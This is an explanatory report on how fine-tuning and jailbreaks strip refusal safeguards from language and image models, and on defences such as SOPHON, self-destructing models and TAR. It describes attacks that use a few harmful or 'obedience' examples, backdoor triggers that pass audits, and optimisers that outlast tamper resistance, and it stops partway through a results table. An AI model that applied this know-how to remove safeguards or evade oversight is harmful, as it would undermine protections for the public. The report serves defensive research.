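# Keeping AI safeguards in place: models that resist fine-tuning, and monitoring of API use

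## How safeguards are removed, and where a defence can stand

Developers train large language models to refuse certain requests, such as for help building a chemical weapon, and those who sell access to a model over the internet often add further checks. A safeguard is any such measure, inside or outside the model, meant to prevent harmful use. Safeguards fail in two main ways. A user can word a request so that the model complies anyway, or someone who can train the model further can remove its refusals altogether. Researchers have tried to prevent both by building models that resist further training, checking how customers use retraining services, and monitoring users' requests. How much any of these can achieve depends heavily on who holds the model's weights.

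### Weights, fine-tuning and refusal training

A language model uses a very large set of learned numbers, its weights, to turn input text into output text. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion of them. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) use "open-weight" for models whose weights anyone can download, modify and fine-tune. They distinguish this from "open source" because many developers who publish the weights withhold the training data or the full code. The provider of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, and users send requests through an interface, the API.

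Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data. In the simplest case the data consist of prompts, each paired with the answer that the trainer wants. The computer measures how improbable the model finds the wanted answers (the usual measure is the negative logarithm of their probability), and the total over all examples is the loss. It then works out the gradient, a list with one entry per weight that gives how steeply the loss climbs when that weight goes up, and shifts every weight a little the other way:

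new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small number that sets the size of each step. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes full fine-tuning as "repeatedly following the gradient". Common methods adjust the step in various ways but follow the same principle. The paper's own technique, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the original weights and trains only small matrices added beside them. This cut the number of trainable weights for GPT-3 by a factor of 10,000 and made fine-tuning far cheaper.

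Refusal training is a kind of fine-tuning. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, lists the usual methods as training on example refusals and reinforcement learning in which the reward comes from human preferences or from another AI system that applies written principles. According to the Forum, these methods change surface behaviour but not underlying capabilities. A model that declines to explain how to make a weapon may still have the relevant knowledge. Fine-tuning updates the model by the same rule whatever the examples contain, so training on answers that comply with harmful requests can reverse refusal training.

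### Three routes to misuse

Prompting needs no access beyond an ordinary account. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with a request its developer trained it to refuse, for instance by rephrasing the request, splitting it into innocent-looking steps or setting it in another context. The attacker doesn't change the model, so the provider of a closed model still controls the weights, any filters and the account, and can patch a weakness once it is discovered. However, the Frontier Model Forum warns of "over-refusal", where a patched model starts to turn away legitimate requests, such as medical questions.

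A customer can also fine-tune a closed model through a service sold by its provider. The customer uploads a dataset, the provider trains a copy of the model on its own servers, and the customer queries that copy through the API without receiving its weights. According to *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), the customer chooses only the data, while the provider chooses the training algorithm and its settings and may filter or alter the data. The provider also decides whether to deploy the resulting model.

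Anyone who downloads a model's weights can tamper with them, either by fine-tuning on any data for as long as their budget lasts or by altering the weights and internal activations directly. In *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models*, Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023) pointed out that this bypasses every filter on an API, and they argued that cheaper fine-tuning would enable more people to misuse models. Before release, the developer can choose the training data and method, or decide not to publish the weights. After release, it has almost no control. A licence may forbid harmful uses, but Özcan and colleagues consider such terms hard to enforce, and nobody can recall weights once others have copied them.

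### Where a defence can stand

A developer can build a defence into the model's weights. A provider can build one into its fine-tuning service or apply one to requests and answers. The table shows which routes each defence can cover.

| Route to misuse | Defence in the weights | Defence in the fine-tuning service | Defence in the traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak through an API | Only if the developer trained against jailbreaks | No | Yes |
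| Fine-tuning through a provider's service | If it survives the training | Yes | Yes, once the customer queries the new model |
| Altering downloaded weights | If it survives the tampering | No | No |

Defences in a model's weights are copied along with the model, so they are the only kind that can still work after a download. They include ordinary refusal training, attempts to leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data, and non-fine-tunable learning. A system named SOPHON uses this last approach, aiming to make forbidden fine-tuning take at least as much effort as training from scratch.

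In the fine-tuning service, the provider can vet customers, scan their datasets, add safety examples, and compare the model's behaviour before and after fine-tuning. It could in principle also repeat the whole refusal training each time. Huang and colleagues give two reasons why providers usually do not: repeating it for every request takes too much computation, and the extra training may make the model worse at the task the customer paid for.

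Some defences monitor the traffic between users and a model. They include classifiers, which are separate models that label a request or an answer as harmful or harmless. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, for example, screen each request and answer. Other defences track an account's behaviour over time. A company that hosts an open-weight model for its customers can run such filters too, but someone who runs the model on a private machine in order to misuse it will leave them out.

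Resistance to fine-tuning and resistance to jailbreaks are separate properties. A method that makes refusals hard to train away protects against changes to the weights, but a jailbreak doesn't change the weights. A model could therefore withstand thousands of steps of harmful training and still be jailbroken by a well-chosen prompt. Models that resist a jailbreak can also lose that resistance through fine-tuning. In a 2023 experiment (below), role-play instructions that the original models mostly resisted became effective after a little fine-tuning.

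Authors often recommend a defence as "model-agnostic", meaning that developers can apply it to many models without redesigning it for each. A model-agnostic training method works on many architectures. Guards outside the model can meet this standard more easily, since a filter that reads only text can work with any model that reads and writes text. Detectors that read a model's internal activations don't meet it, because developers generally have to retrain them for each new version.

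"Model-agnostic meta-learning" is an algorithm that searches for starting weights from which a model can learn a new task in a few update steps. It is called model-agnostic because it works with any model trained by gradient descent. Meta-learning has also been used as a defence. *Can Foundation Models Be Safe When Adversaries Can Customize Them?* (2023), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes a "self-destructing model", for which researchers used meta-learning to find weights from which a harmful task would be hard to learn. In a constrained setting, an adversary who fine-tuned the model for that task gained little over starting from random weights. The article calls the work "extremely nascent".

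### How to measure an attack and a defence

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the harmful result the attacker wants, typically a harmful answer to a test question. It depends on which questions are asked, how many tries the attacker gets and who judges the answers, so rates from different studies can rarely be compared directly.

A detector's detection rate (or recall) is the share of harmful cases it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Moving the detector's threshold usually improves one rate and worsens the other. When misuse is rare, even a low false positive rate can make most alarms false. For example, if a service received a million requests a day, 100 of them harmful, a classifier with a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1% would catch 95 harmful requests and flag 9,999 harmless ones, so about 99%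 of its alarms would be false.

Huang and colleagues ask that defences against fine-tuning provide both resistance and stability. Resistance means that the model stays harmless after training on the user's data, and stability means that it learns the user's legitimate task about as well as it would have without the defence. Without the second requirement, a provider could get perfect resistance by preventing the model from learning anything, which no customer would pay for.

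### What a little fine-tuning did in 2023

Much of the later work responds to an experiment by Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned two models. One was GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, where they could change only the number of passes through the data. The other was Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat, which they fine-tuned themselves. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories that the two companies' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored each answer for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The "harmfulness rate" is the share of answers that scored 5, which is in effect a strict attack success rate.

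| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before → after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples without harmful content, designed to instil obedience (highest result) | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca, a common instruction dataset | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
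| Dolly, another such dataset | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The starting values differ from row to row because each dataset came with its own standing instructions to the model. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 on OpenAI's service and took five update steps on Llama-2. Those few steps largely removed refusals that developers had used thousands or millions of examples to train. Qi and colleagues took this as a sign that refusal training makes only fairly shallow changes to a model, which fits the Frontier Model Forum's description.

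The last two rows cover fine-tuning done without harmful intent. Alpaca and Dolly are meant to make models more useful, and a company could have trained on either without suspecting that its model would answer questions it used to refuse. The effect is weaker than in deliberate attacks and does not appear with all benign data. Huang and colleagues gave a Llama-2 model safety training, then fine-tuned it at a deliberately low learning rate on a dataset for judging the sentiment of sentences. The model's harmfulness hardly changed. When they mixed in harmful examples, harmfulness rose with the share of those examples, but accuracy on the sentiment task stayed almost the same, so a customer or provider who checked only accuracy would not have noticed the change.

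Qi and colleagues also tried the obvious remedy, inspecting the uploaded data. Of their 100 openly harmful instructions, OpenAI's general moderation tool flagged 17%, and two other tools flagged 4% and 6%. As far as they could tell, the fine-tuning service's own checks flagged none. GPT-4, used as a judge, flagged all 100, so a much better filter was already possible. But it flagged none of the obedience examples, which contain nothing objectionable.

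Adding safety examples to the training data worked better. Mixing 100 of them into the 100-example attack cut the resulting harmfulness rate from 91.8% to 23.0%, still well above the original 1.8%. Testing the finished model can also miss harmful behaviour that depends on a hidden trigger. The team produced a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that scored 4.2% on the ordinary test and 63.3% when the trigger was present. An auditor who did not know the trigger would probably have passed the model.

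These results are for models from 2023, and OpenAI, which received them before publication, may have tightened its checks since. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, still lists the weakness as a limitation of refusal training and says that dozens of harmful examples can be enough to exploit it. Stanford HAI concluded that a closed model with a fine-tuning service has a risk profile closer to that of an open one. This is fair for the attacker's cost and effort, which were similar for the two models, but less so for what happens after the attack, because OpenAI could still monitor the altered GPT-3.5 Turbo and switch it off, while Meta could do neither with Llama-2.

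### How far open-weight models lag behind

The value of a closed provider's safeguards depends partly on how soon an equally capable model can be downloaded. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI capabilities, estimated that this lag averaged four months from January to late May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better on an index of many benchmarks. Requiring the open model to score strictly higher than the closed one raised the estimate to six months. Both figures may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and because leading companies do not always release their best models.

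Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) has the newest measurements of how long open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores. As of 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* projects that the lag could grow to as much as nine months for Chinese models, many of them open-weight, if tighter chip controls and new barriers to copying from Western models take hold.

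For misuse, how far open-weight models trail closed ones in dangerous skills matters more than how far they trail in general, and the best figures are for hacking. The British government's AI Security Institute, AISI, found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026 by the Chinese company Z.ai, trailed closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from a lag of six to ten months in its earlier tests. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. The tests differ, so the two results do not show that the gap is growing again. GLM-5.3 is capable enough to do damage. A report of 29 October, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, found that it turned public security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000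 each.

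## SOPHON: training a model so that forbidden fine-tuning fails

A few steps of harmful fine-tuning undo ordinary refusal training. In non-fine-tunable learning, the developer tries to prevent this by searching, before release, for weights that keep the model good at its normal job but make a chosen forbidden task very hard to learn. The SOPHON paper named the approach in 2024 and introduced a method for image models. SOPHON finds such weights by repeatedly simulating an attacker's fine-tuning during training, an idea that a Stanford group had already tried on a very small language model.

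### Self-destructing models

The HAI article on "self-destructing models" is based on Stanford research by Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2023). In *Self-Destructing Models*, they argued that developers should expect their weights to leak eventually. Meta had given Llama only to people who accepted its terms, and copies still ended up on BitTorrent. Export controls on chips would not help much either, because adapting a finished model takes far less hardware than training one. They therefore wanted to build a last line of defence into the weights, a problem they called "task blocking". The released model should be no better a starting point for a harmful task than an untrained model with random weights.

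They measured this by giving an attacker a fixed number of examples of the harmful task and comparing two starting points:

advantage of the released model = best score from the released weights − best score from random weights

"Best" means the best result the attacker gets after trying different learning rates and other settings. If blocking works fully, the advantage is zero or negative. Henderson and colleagues also defined a version for attackers with plenty of data, which measures how much computation the released weights save, but they tested only the scarce-data version.

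Henderson and colleagues' training method has an inner and an outer loop. In the inner loop, a simulated attacker fine-tunes a copy of the model on the harmful task for a few steps. The outer loop changes the original weights so that the attacker's copy would have done worse, while keeping the loss on a desired task low. On a yes-or-no task, the model with the highest loss gets every answer wrong, so an attacker can make it perfect by swapping yes and no. They therefore let the simulated attacker correct the outputs this way before measuring the loss.

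The researchers tested the method on BERT-tiny with a collection of professional biographies, aiming to let the model identify a person's profession but not their gender. They first replaced all pronouns with neutral ones, because otherwise even a model with random weights could learn to recognise gender with over 90% accuracy from ten examples. The attacker could try 50 combinations of settings and train for up to 1,000 steps. With every amount of data tested, fine-tuning the blocked model to recognise gender worked about as poorly as starting from random weights, while the model still recognised professions well. Simulating 16 attacker steps was enough to get this result. An older technique, which removes gender information from the model without simulating any fine-tuning, did not visibly hinder the attacker.

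The defence was trained against 16 steps of fine-tuning and held for 1,000, which is encouraging, but this was one pair of tasks on a tiny model. Henderson and colleagues did not test attackers who add small trainable parts to the model, as LoRA does. They also trained the model on the profession task while blocking the other, so the experiment is weak evidence of whether users could still fine-tune it for useful tasks the developer had not thought of.

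### What SOPHON is meant to achieve

*SOPHON* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to larger image models. The team, from Zhejiang University and the Chinese company Ant Group, named the method after a supercomputer that aliens use to sabotage science on Earth in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Earlier researchers had worked on "non-transferable learning", which makes a model, as released, perform badly on a forbidden task. Deng and colleagues pointed out that an attacker can undo this with a little fine-tuning, because the training doesn't account for fine-tuning.

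Deng and colleagues set three goals. Intactness means that the model does its original task about as well as before. Non-transferability means that it does the forbidden task badly as released, and non-fine-tunability means that it still does the task badly after an attacker has fine-tuned it. The baseline is again training from scratch, because an attacker always has that option. The defence has worked if fine-tuning the protected model gives the attacker no better a result than training from scratch. If the result is better than that but worse than fine-tuning an unprotected model would give, they count it as a partial success for the attacker.

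Written as a single objective, the developer looks for weights θ that

minimise  −E[L(φ(f_θ))] on forbidden data + μ × E[L(f_θ)] on original data

Here f_θ is the model with weights θ, L is the loss, and φ is a way of fine-tuning, so φ(f_θ) is the model after the attacker has fine-tuned it. E is an average over the data and, in the first term, also over many ways of fine-tuning. Because of the minus sign, minimising the first term makes the attacker's final loss as large as possible. The second term keeps the loss on the original task small, and μ sets the weight of this term.

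φ is the difficult part because fine-tuning is a long series of small updates, and no formula gives its result in advance. SOPHON therefore runs a short version of fine-tuning and uses the result as an estimate.

### The two loops

Training alternates between a loop that suppresses fine-tuning on the forbidden task and one that repairs the original task. In the standard set-up, a round goes as follows:

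1. The program draws the settings of a simulated attacker at random. The learning rate is one of five values from 0.000001 to 0.01, and the batch size (the number of images per update) lies between 50 and 250. The attacker either keeps the whole network or replaces its last layer with random weights. It always uses Adam, a popular update rule that adjusts the step size for each weight.
2. The simulated attacker fine-tunes a copy of the model on forbidden data for 50 steps. After every step, the program measures the copy's loss on other forbidden data.
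3. The program adds up these losses and changes the weights of the original model so that the simulated attack would have gone worse. This is the fine-tuning suppression loop.
4. In the normal training reinforcement loop, the program takes a batch of data from the original task and makes an ordinary training step on it.

Deng and colleagues ran 800 such rounds on three graphics processors, each simulating one attacker per round, for a total of 120,000 simulated attack steps. They counted the loss after every step, not only the last, so a model whose resistance fails early scores worse than one whose resistance fails late.

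### A model with one weight

Suppose a model has a single weight w and its loss on the forbidden task is (w − 2)². The attacker wants to reach w = 2, where the loss is zero. The released model has w = 1 and a loss of 1. The gradient is 2 × (1 − 2) = −2, so an attacker with a learning rate of 0.1 moves to 1 − 0.1 × (−2) = 1.2, and the loss drops to 0.8² = 0.64. At this learning rate, one step from any starting weight w shortens the distance to 2 by a fifth, so the loss after the step is 0.64(w − 2)².

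The defender wants a starting weight that makes this expression large. Its gradient at w = 1 is −1.28, so one step uphill with a learning rate of 0.1 moves w to 0.872. This raises the loss after the attacker's step from 0.64 to 0.81. However, the expression has no maximum. The further w gets from 2, the steeper the slope becomes and the longer the defender's next step. After 50 of these steps, w is about −410 and the loss after the attack is around 109,000. A real network uses the same weights for its original task, and changing them this much would ruin its performance on that task.

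The distance would not protect the model for long either. Each attacker step removes a fifth of it, so the attacker can undo the defender's 50 steps in 27. A bowl-shaped loss has one lowest point, and gradient descent with a sensible learning rate finds it from anywhere. To stop an attacker for good, the developer needs a loss with local optima, where the attacker's training gets stuck while the loss is still high. Networks with millions of weights can have these, and Deng and colleagues try to trap the model in one that is "hard-to-escape". They have no proof that it is deep enough to hold the model, so the evidence has to come from experiments.

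The exact gradient in the example, −1.28, accounts for how moving the starting weight also changes the attacker's step. In a large network, this requires derivatives of derivatives, which take a lot of computation. SOPHON instead takes the gradient where the attacker ended up and applies it directly to the starting weights. In the example this gives 2 × (1.2 − 2) = −1.6, which has the right direction but the wrong size. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that this shortcut may make the method less accurate.

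### Losses that level off

Image classifiers normally train with cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability p that the model gives to the correct class. Maximising this loss causes much the same trouble as in the example, because it has no upper limit and its gradient grows as the model gets worse. The gradient with respect to the model's raw score for the correct class is p − 1, so its size is 0.1 when p is 90% and 0.99 when p is 1%. When Deng and colleagues tried maximising cross-entropy, training became unstable, and in some runs the loss became an invalid number.

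SOPHON instead minimises a loss whose gradient shrinks as the model gets worse at the forbidden task, rather than maximising the usual loss. It uses two such losses for classifiers. Inverse cross-entropy is −log(1 − p), and its gradient for the correct class is p, so it falls from 0.9 to 0.01 in the case above. The other loss measures how far the model's outputs diverge from a uniform distribution, and its gradient vanishes once the model gives every class the same probability.

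The choice of loss affects what the model can still do. Inverse cross-entropy needs labelled images and targets one particular task, so a developer could in principle block the recognition of race from faces and leave other uses of face images alone. The uniform loss needs no labels, but it suppresses every classification task on that kind of image.

Diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step, need a different loss. They normally learn to predict the noise in an image. The "denial of service" loss is the average square of the predicted noise, so minimising it on forbidden images trains the model to predict no noise and leave those images noisy. In the one-weight example, this is like choosing a fixed bad value, say 0, for the weight to have after the attack. The attacker's step takes w to 0.8w + 0.4, so the defender moves to w = −0.5 and stops there. Deng and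 colleagues used the two classifier losses more than 200 times without seeing training break down.

### What the experiments found

The main test used CAFormer, a classifier with 54 million weights, trained on ImageNette, a set of photographs in ten easily distinguished classes. The forbidden task was classifying CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, also in ten classes. The defender used half of the CIFAR-10 training images, and the attacker fine-tuned on the other half for 20 epochs (passes through the data), or 5,000 steps. The table gives the final accuracy on the forbidden task. Training from scratch reached 62.7%, and guessing would give about 10%.

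| What the attacker trains | Unprotected model | Non-transferable learning | SOPHON |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 84.8% | 84.4% | 15.2% |
| All weights, with a new last layer | 85.1% | 86.7% | 13.3% |
| Only a new last layer | 44.5% | 56.2% | 10.4% |

SOPHON lowered the model's accuracy on the original task from 99.6% to 96.2%. Non-transferable learning lowered it further, to 90.2%, and gave almost no protection against an attacker who trained all the weights.

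The results for other forbidden datasets look much the same. These attackers trained all weights for 20 epochs:

| Forbidden dataset | From scratch | Unprotected model | SOPHON |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 62.7% | 84.9% | 14.3% |
| CINIC (the same classes, more images) | 51.3% | 74.4% | 8.8% |
| STL (similar classes, few images) | 46.3% | 71.7% | 11.0% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 98.4% | 99.0% | 11.8% |
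| SVHN (digits in colour photographs) | 84.8% | 93.2% | 19.6% |

Accuracy on SVHN stayed at 19.6% after the first epoch, which suggests that the model was predicting the same class for every image.

To test SOPHON on image generation, the team trained a diffusion model on CIFAR-100, a collection of everyday objects and animals, and blocked it from learning faces from a set of celebrity photographs. A lower error on the faces is better for the attacker. A model trained from scratch reached an error of 0.479 after 20 epochs, and the unprotected model was below that after one. The protected model started at 0.990 and was still at 0.705 after 20 epochs, when it could barely remove noise from a face. Protection raised the error on the original images only from 0.478 to 0.500. Results were similar on a second set of faces, the seventh forbidden dataset overall.

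The six architectures were this diffusion model, CAFormer and four older classifiers. After an attack, the protected classifiers reached 11.9% to 18.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Protection lowered the accuracy of all five classifiers on their original task by 3.4 to 4.2 percentage points. The larger models kept a higher accuracy, and Deng and colleagues suggest that size makes it easier to combine the two goals. The results hardly support this, because the larger models were also slightly better before protection.

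### A longer attack

The most important result came from varying the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into updates. The team tried five. With the three that adapt the step size during training, the protected model's accuracy was still rising at the end of the 20 epochs, so the team ran those three for another 30.

| Optimiser | From scratch, 20 epochs | Unprotected, 20 epochs | SOPHON, 20 epochs | SOPHON, 50 epochs |
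|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 62.2% | 85.0% | 10.6% | not run |
| Nesterov | 62.6% | 84.9% | 10.4% | not run |
| Adagrad | 64.2% | 84.6% | 22.2% | 49.8% |
| Adadelta | 64.4% | 87.3% | 56.4% | 78.8% |
| Adam | 63.5% | 89.9% | 50.2% | 75.6% |

With Adadelta and Adam, the attacker ended up with much higher accuracy than training from scratch gives, which is a partial success by the team's own definition. (The Adagrad figure is an average over runs that differed enormously.) Deng and colleagues stress that this took what they put at ten times the effort, 40 to 50 epochs instead of three or four, for a gain of 10 to 13 points. The extra effort is real, but an attacker who trains from scratch cannot get those points by training longer. With Adam, training from scratch had reached 62.7% after five epochs and gained less than one point in the next fifteen. An attacker who is willing to train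 for longer is therefore better off starting from the protected model.

Fine-tuning with Adam also overcame the defence, even though every simulated attacker had used Adam, so an unfamiliar method can't explain that failure. The defence probably failed because the real attack was much longer. It ran for about 12,500 steps, while the simulated attacks lasted 50, a fifth of one epoch. Simulating longer attacks might delay the failure, but it would take more compute, and the real attacker could still train for longer.

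The team also varied the learning rate and batch size, and found no setting at which the protected model reliably learned the forbidden task within 20 epochs. At the two lowest learning rates, the protected model's accuracy fell to about 1%. Random guessing among ten equally common classes would give 10%, so a model that scores only 1% must be using some information about the correct class to avoid it. Henderson and colleagues had guarded against this with their correction for swapped answers. With ten classes an attacker can't simply swap two answers, but the low accuracy suggests that SOPHON hid part of the forbidden knowledge rather than removing it.

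### What the claim leaves open

Both SOPHON and self-destructing models require the developer to name the forbidden task in advance and collect examples of it. That is feasible when the task is recognising ten kinds of object. For a general model, the list of harmful uses is long and vague, and some datasets, such as instructions for making weapons, are themselves dangerous to hold. Henderson and colleagues raised both problems. They also noted that whoever decides which tasks count as harmful may bring their own biases to the decision.

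The experiments also do not show how well a protected classifier would learn a permitted task. Deng and colleagues measured intactness by accuracy on the original dataset, but people download open-weight models largely to adapt them to new tasks. If SOPHON also hinders fine-tuning on tasks similar to the forbidden one, the protection makes the model less useful.

The comparison with training from scratch also means much more for some tasks than for others. An attacker can easily reach 98.4% on handwritten digits by training from scratch, so it matters little that the protected model stays at 11.8%. The guarantee would matter far more for a large language model, because few attackers could afford to train one. Even then, the attacker can switch to an equally capable unprotected model, if one is available.

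Scale is another problem, because each round of SOPHON simulates a series of attacks and GPT-3 has more than 3,000 times as many weights as CAFormer. Deng and colleagues tested no text models and left them to future work. Others have since worked on tamper-resistant safeguards for chatbots. Deng's team reports that SOPHON also held in a preliminary test against LoRA, but gives no figures. Their threat model includes an attacker who knows about SOPHON and tries to neutralise it, but they tested only standard fine-tuning methods, none designed to do this. The programme committee that accepted the paper for the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy raised a similar concern, noting that it was unclear how the results would carry over to training methods and domains the team had not tried.

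### An independent test

In *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning*, Hong, Xiang and Liu (2025) tested SOPHON and four non-transferable learning methods on a common benchmark. For the attacks, they used an older type of network and two photo collections, CIFAR and STL, which have the same ten classes. One collection served as the original task and the other as the forbidden one.

SOPHON did much worse here than in its inventors' tests. Its accuracy on the original task was 69.5%, compared with 88.2% for ordinary training, while none of the other four methods lost more than five points. Fine-tuning on a tenth of the training data raised its accuracy on the forbidden task from 24.8% to 72.9%, more than the 65.7% an ordinary model reached on the forbidden images without fine-tuning. The 72.9% was also the highest figure among the five methods, although SOPHON was the only one designed to withstand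 this attack. Attackers who had forbidden images but no labels reached at most 56.7%.

This set-up was hard for SOPHON. If both collections contain cats, the model has to recognise cats in one and fail to recognise them in the other, even after training, and nearly everything it has learned about the original task helps with the forbidden one. ImageNette and CIFAR-10 overlap less. The test shows that the original figures depend on the choice of tasks and network, though it does not refute them. Many of the misuses that worry developers resemble this harder case, since knowledge useful for medicine or computer security is often useful for harm too. Hong and colleagues also criticise the very large number of training epochs that defences like SOPHON require.

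### Successors for image generators

Several members of the SOPHON team later worked on text-to-image models. In *PATRONUS*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2025) built the safety filter into the model's decoder, the part that turns its internal representation into a picture, to keep attackers from deleting the filter. They trained the decoder to turn unsafe content into an empty image, then used simulated fine-tuning, much as in SOPHON, to harden both the decoder and the part that generates the content.

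SOPHON reports that the protected model still produced nothing recognisable for unsafe prompts after 500 steps of malicious fine-tuning, while two earlier defences, ESD and SafeGen, failed after about two and ten steps. This is a large improvement, but 500 steps is a modest budget. The attacks on SOPHON's classifier ran for 5,000 steps before the team extended them, and the attacker did better than training from scratch only in the extended runs. The two models are too different for a direct comparison, but a 500-step test can't rule out the same slow recovery. The team claims resistance only "within a given budget".

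Other groups call the same goal "immunization". *GIFT* (2025) describes a method for text-to-image models that is meant to preserve their ability to draw harmless subjects, and reports better resistance than both ESD and IMMA, an earlier immunization method. Both are weak baselines, because ESD lasted about two steps in the PATRONUS tests and IMMA has since done badly in an independent study.

*Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined four methods, including IMMA, on image generation and classification. Such methods typically train against a simulated attacker, as SOPHON does, and the researchers tested them against attackers that behaved slightly differently. They changed the attacker's data, the training settings or the form of the starting weights, one at a time. Each kind of change weakened the protection substantially,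 and in many cases the immunized model relearned the forbidden skill nearly as well as an unprotected one. One method protects the styles of several artists at once. Against the attacker it was built for, it lowered the similarity between the model's pictures and the artists' work by 21% on average. After a single change of settings the figure was −5%, meaning the protected model imitated the artists slightly better than the unprotected one.

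For two of the changes, the researchers tried to fix this by simulating a wider range of attackers, including the kind of variation the defence would face, but the protection still fell well below its original level. SOPHON was not among the four methods tested. It already varies the learning rate and batch size of its simulated attackers, which may make it less dependent on any one of them. But in its developers' own tests, its protection failed after long enough fine-tuning with Adam, the optimiser used in its simulated attacks.

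## Tamper-resistant safeguards for language models, and their retesting

In 2024, two groups reported safeguards for chatbots that survived far larger amounts of harmful fine-tuning than ordinary refusal training does. One method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), uses simulated fine-tuning as a training signal, as SOPHON does for image models. The other, representation noising (RepNoise), is designed to delete harmful information from the model's internal activations. With SEAM, a third method reported in 2025, harmful fine-tuning damages the model's general ability. Other researchers have since retested all three and found them easier to defeat than the first results suggested.

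### What TAR is meant to withstand

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) assumed an attacker who has the weights and can fine-tune them freely, but doesn't have access to a large fraction of the computing power used in the original training. Their threat model excluded jailbreaks.

Its main aim was to keep hazardous knowledge out of reach, which the team measured with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. The questions cover expert knowledge close to the dangerous material, but not the material itself. Random guessing scores 25%. To measure general ability, the team used MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, excluding those related to the hazardous field.

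The team also adapted the two earlier methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta chatbot with 8 billion weights. SOPHON never produced a usable model despite heavy tuning. Its models scored 23% to 27% on the general questions, about the same as guessing. The adapted self-destructing model scored 36% to 49%, compared with 67% to 68% for the original chatbot.

### How TAR trains a model

TAR begins with an ordinary unlearning step called Random Mapping. For each token (a word or part of a word) in a hazardous text, the program picks a fixed random vector and trains the model so that its activations at that token point in the same direction as the vector. The program also keeps training the model on normal prediction of harmless text. After this step, the model answers biosecurity questions at about chance level, but the knowledge is easy to restore with fine-tuning. Such attacks raised its accuracy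 to 61.6% on average, compared with 70.5% for the original chatbot.

The second stage makes the safeguard harder to remove. In each of 750 rounds, simulated attackers fine-tune copies of the model for 64 steps. The biosecurity version uses six attackers with different learning rates and training texts. Some train on hazardous biology from the start, while others begin with harmless text. The program tests the safeguard at regular intervals during each attack, using hazardous texts that the attacker has not trained on, so one simulated attack can stand in for several shorter ones. It then adjusts the original weights so that the safeguard would have better withstood the attacks, using the same gradient shortcut as SOPHON.

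The same update includes a term that preserves ordinary ability. The full objective is to find weights θ that

minimise  λ_TR × E[L_TR(attack(θ))] on hazardous data + λ_retain × L_retain(θ) on harmless data

Here attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack, E is an average over attackers, and L_TR is a loss that is low when the safeguard has survived. L_retain is the usual prediction loss on harmless text plus the squared distance between the model's activations on that text and the activations it had before the second stage. The two λs set how much each goal counts. The team set λ_retain to 1, and λ_TR to 4 for biosecurity and cybersecurity and 3 for chemical security.

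The choice of L_TR made a large difference. When the team tried to maximise the attacker's own loss, the model learned to raise that loss sharply in the first few simulated steps, after which the attacker quickly recovered. TAR therefore maximises entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over all possible next tokens. Llama-3 has 128,256 tokens, so entropy peaks at the natural logarithm of that number, about 11.76, when every token is equally likely. A model that stays near this peak throughout an attack is learning nothing useful about hazardous text. In one trial attack of 1,000 steps, the attacker's loss never dropped below 7, the loss from guessing among about 1,100 equally likely tokens. The team also compared simulated attacks of 8 to 64 steps and found that training against longer ones kept the loss high for longer, so a developer can increase resistance by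 using more compute.

### TAR's results and their cost

The team attacked the biosecurity model in 26 ways and each of the other two in 24, usually for 500 steps. The table compares TAR with RMU, an earlier unlearning method that also scrambles activations but does not use simulated attacks.

| Field | General knowledge, original → TAR | Hazardous knowledge, original | TAR as released | TAR after attacks (average) | RMU after attacks (average) |
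|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 67.3% → 54.7% | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 64.9% |
| Chemical security | 68.2% → 56.5% | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 46.0% |
| Cybersecurity | 68.2% → 60.7% | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 42.2% |

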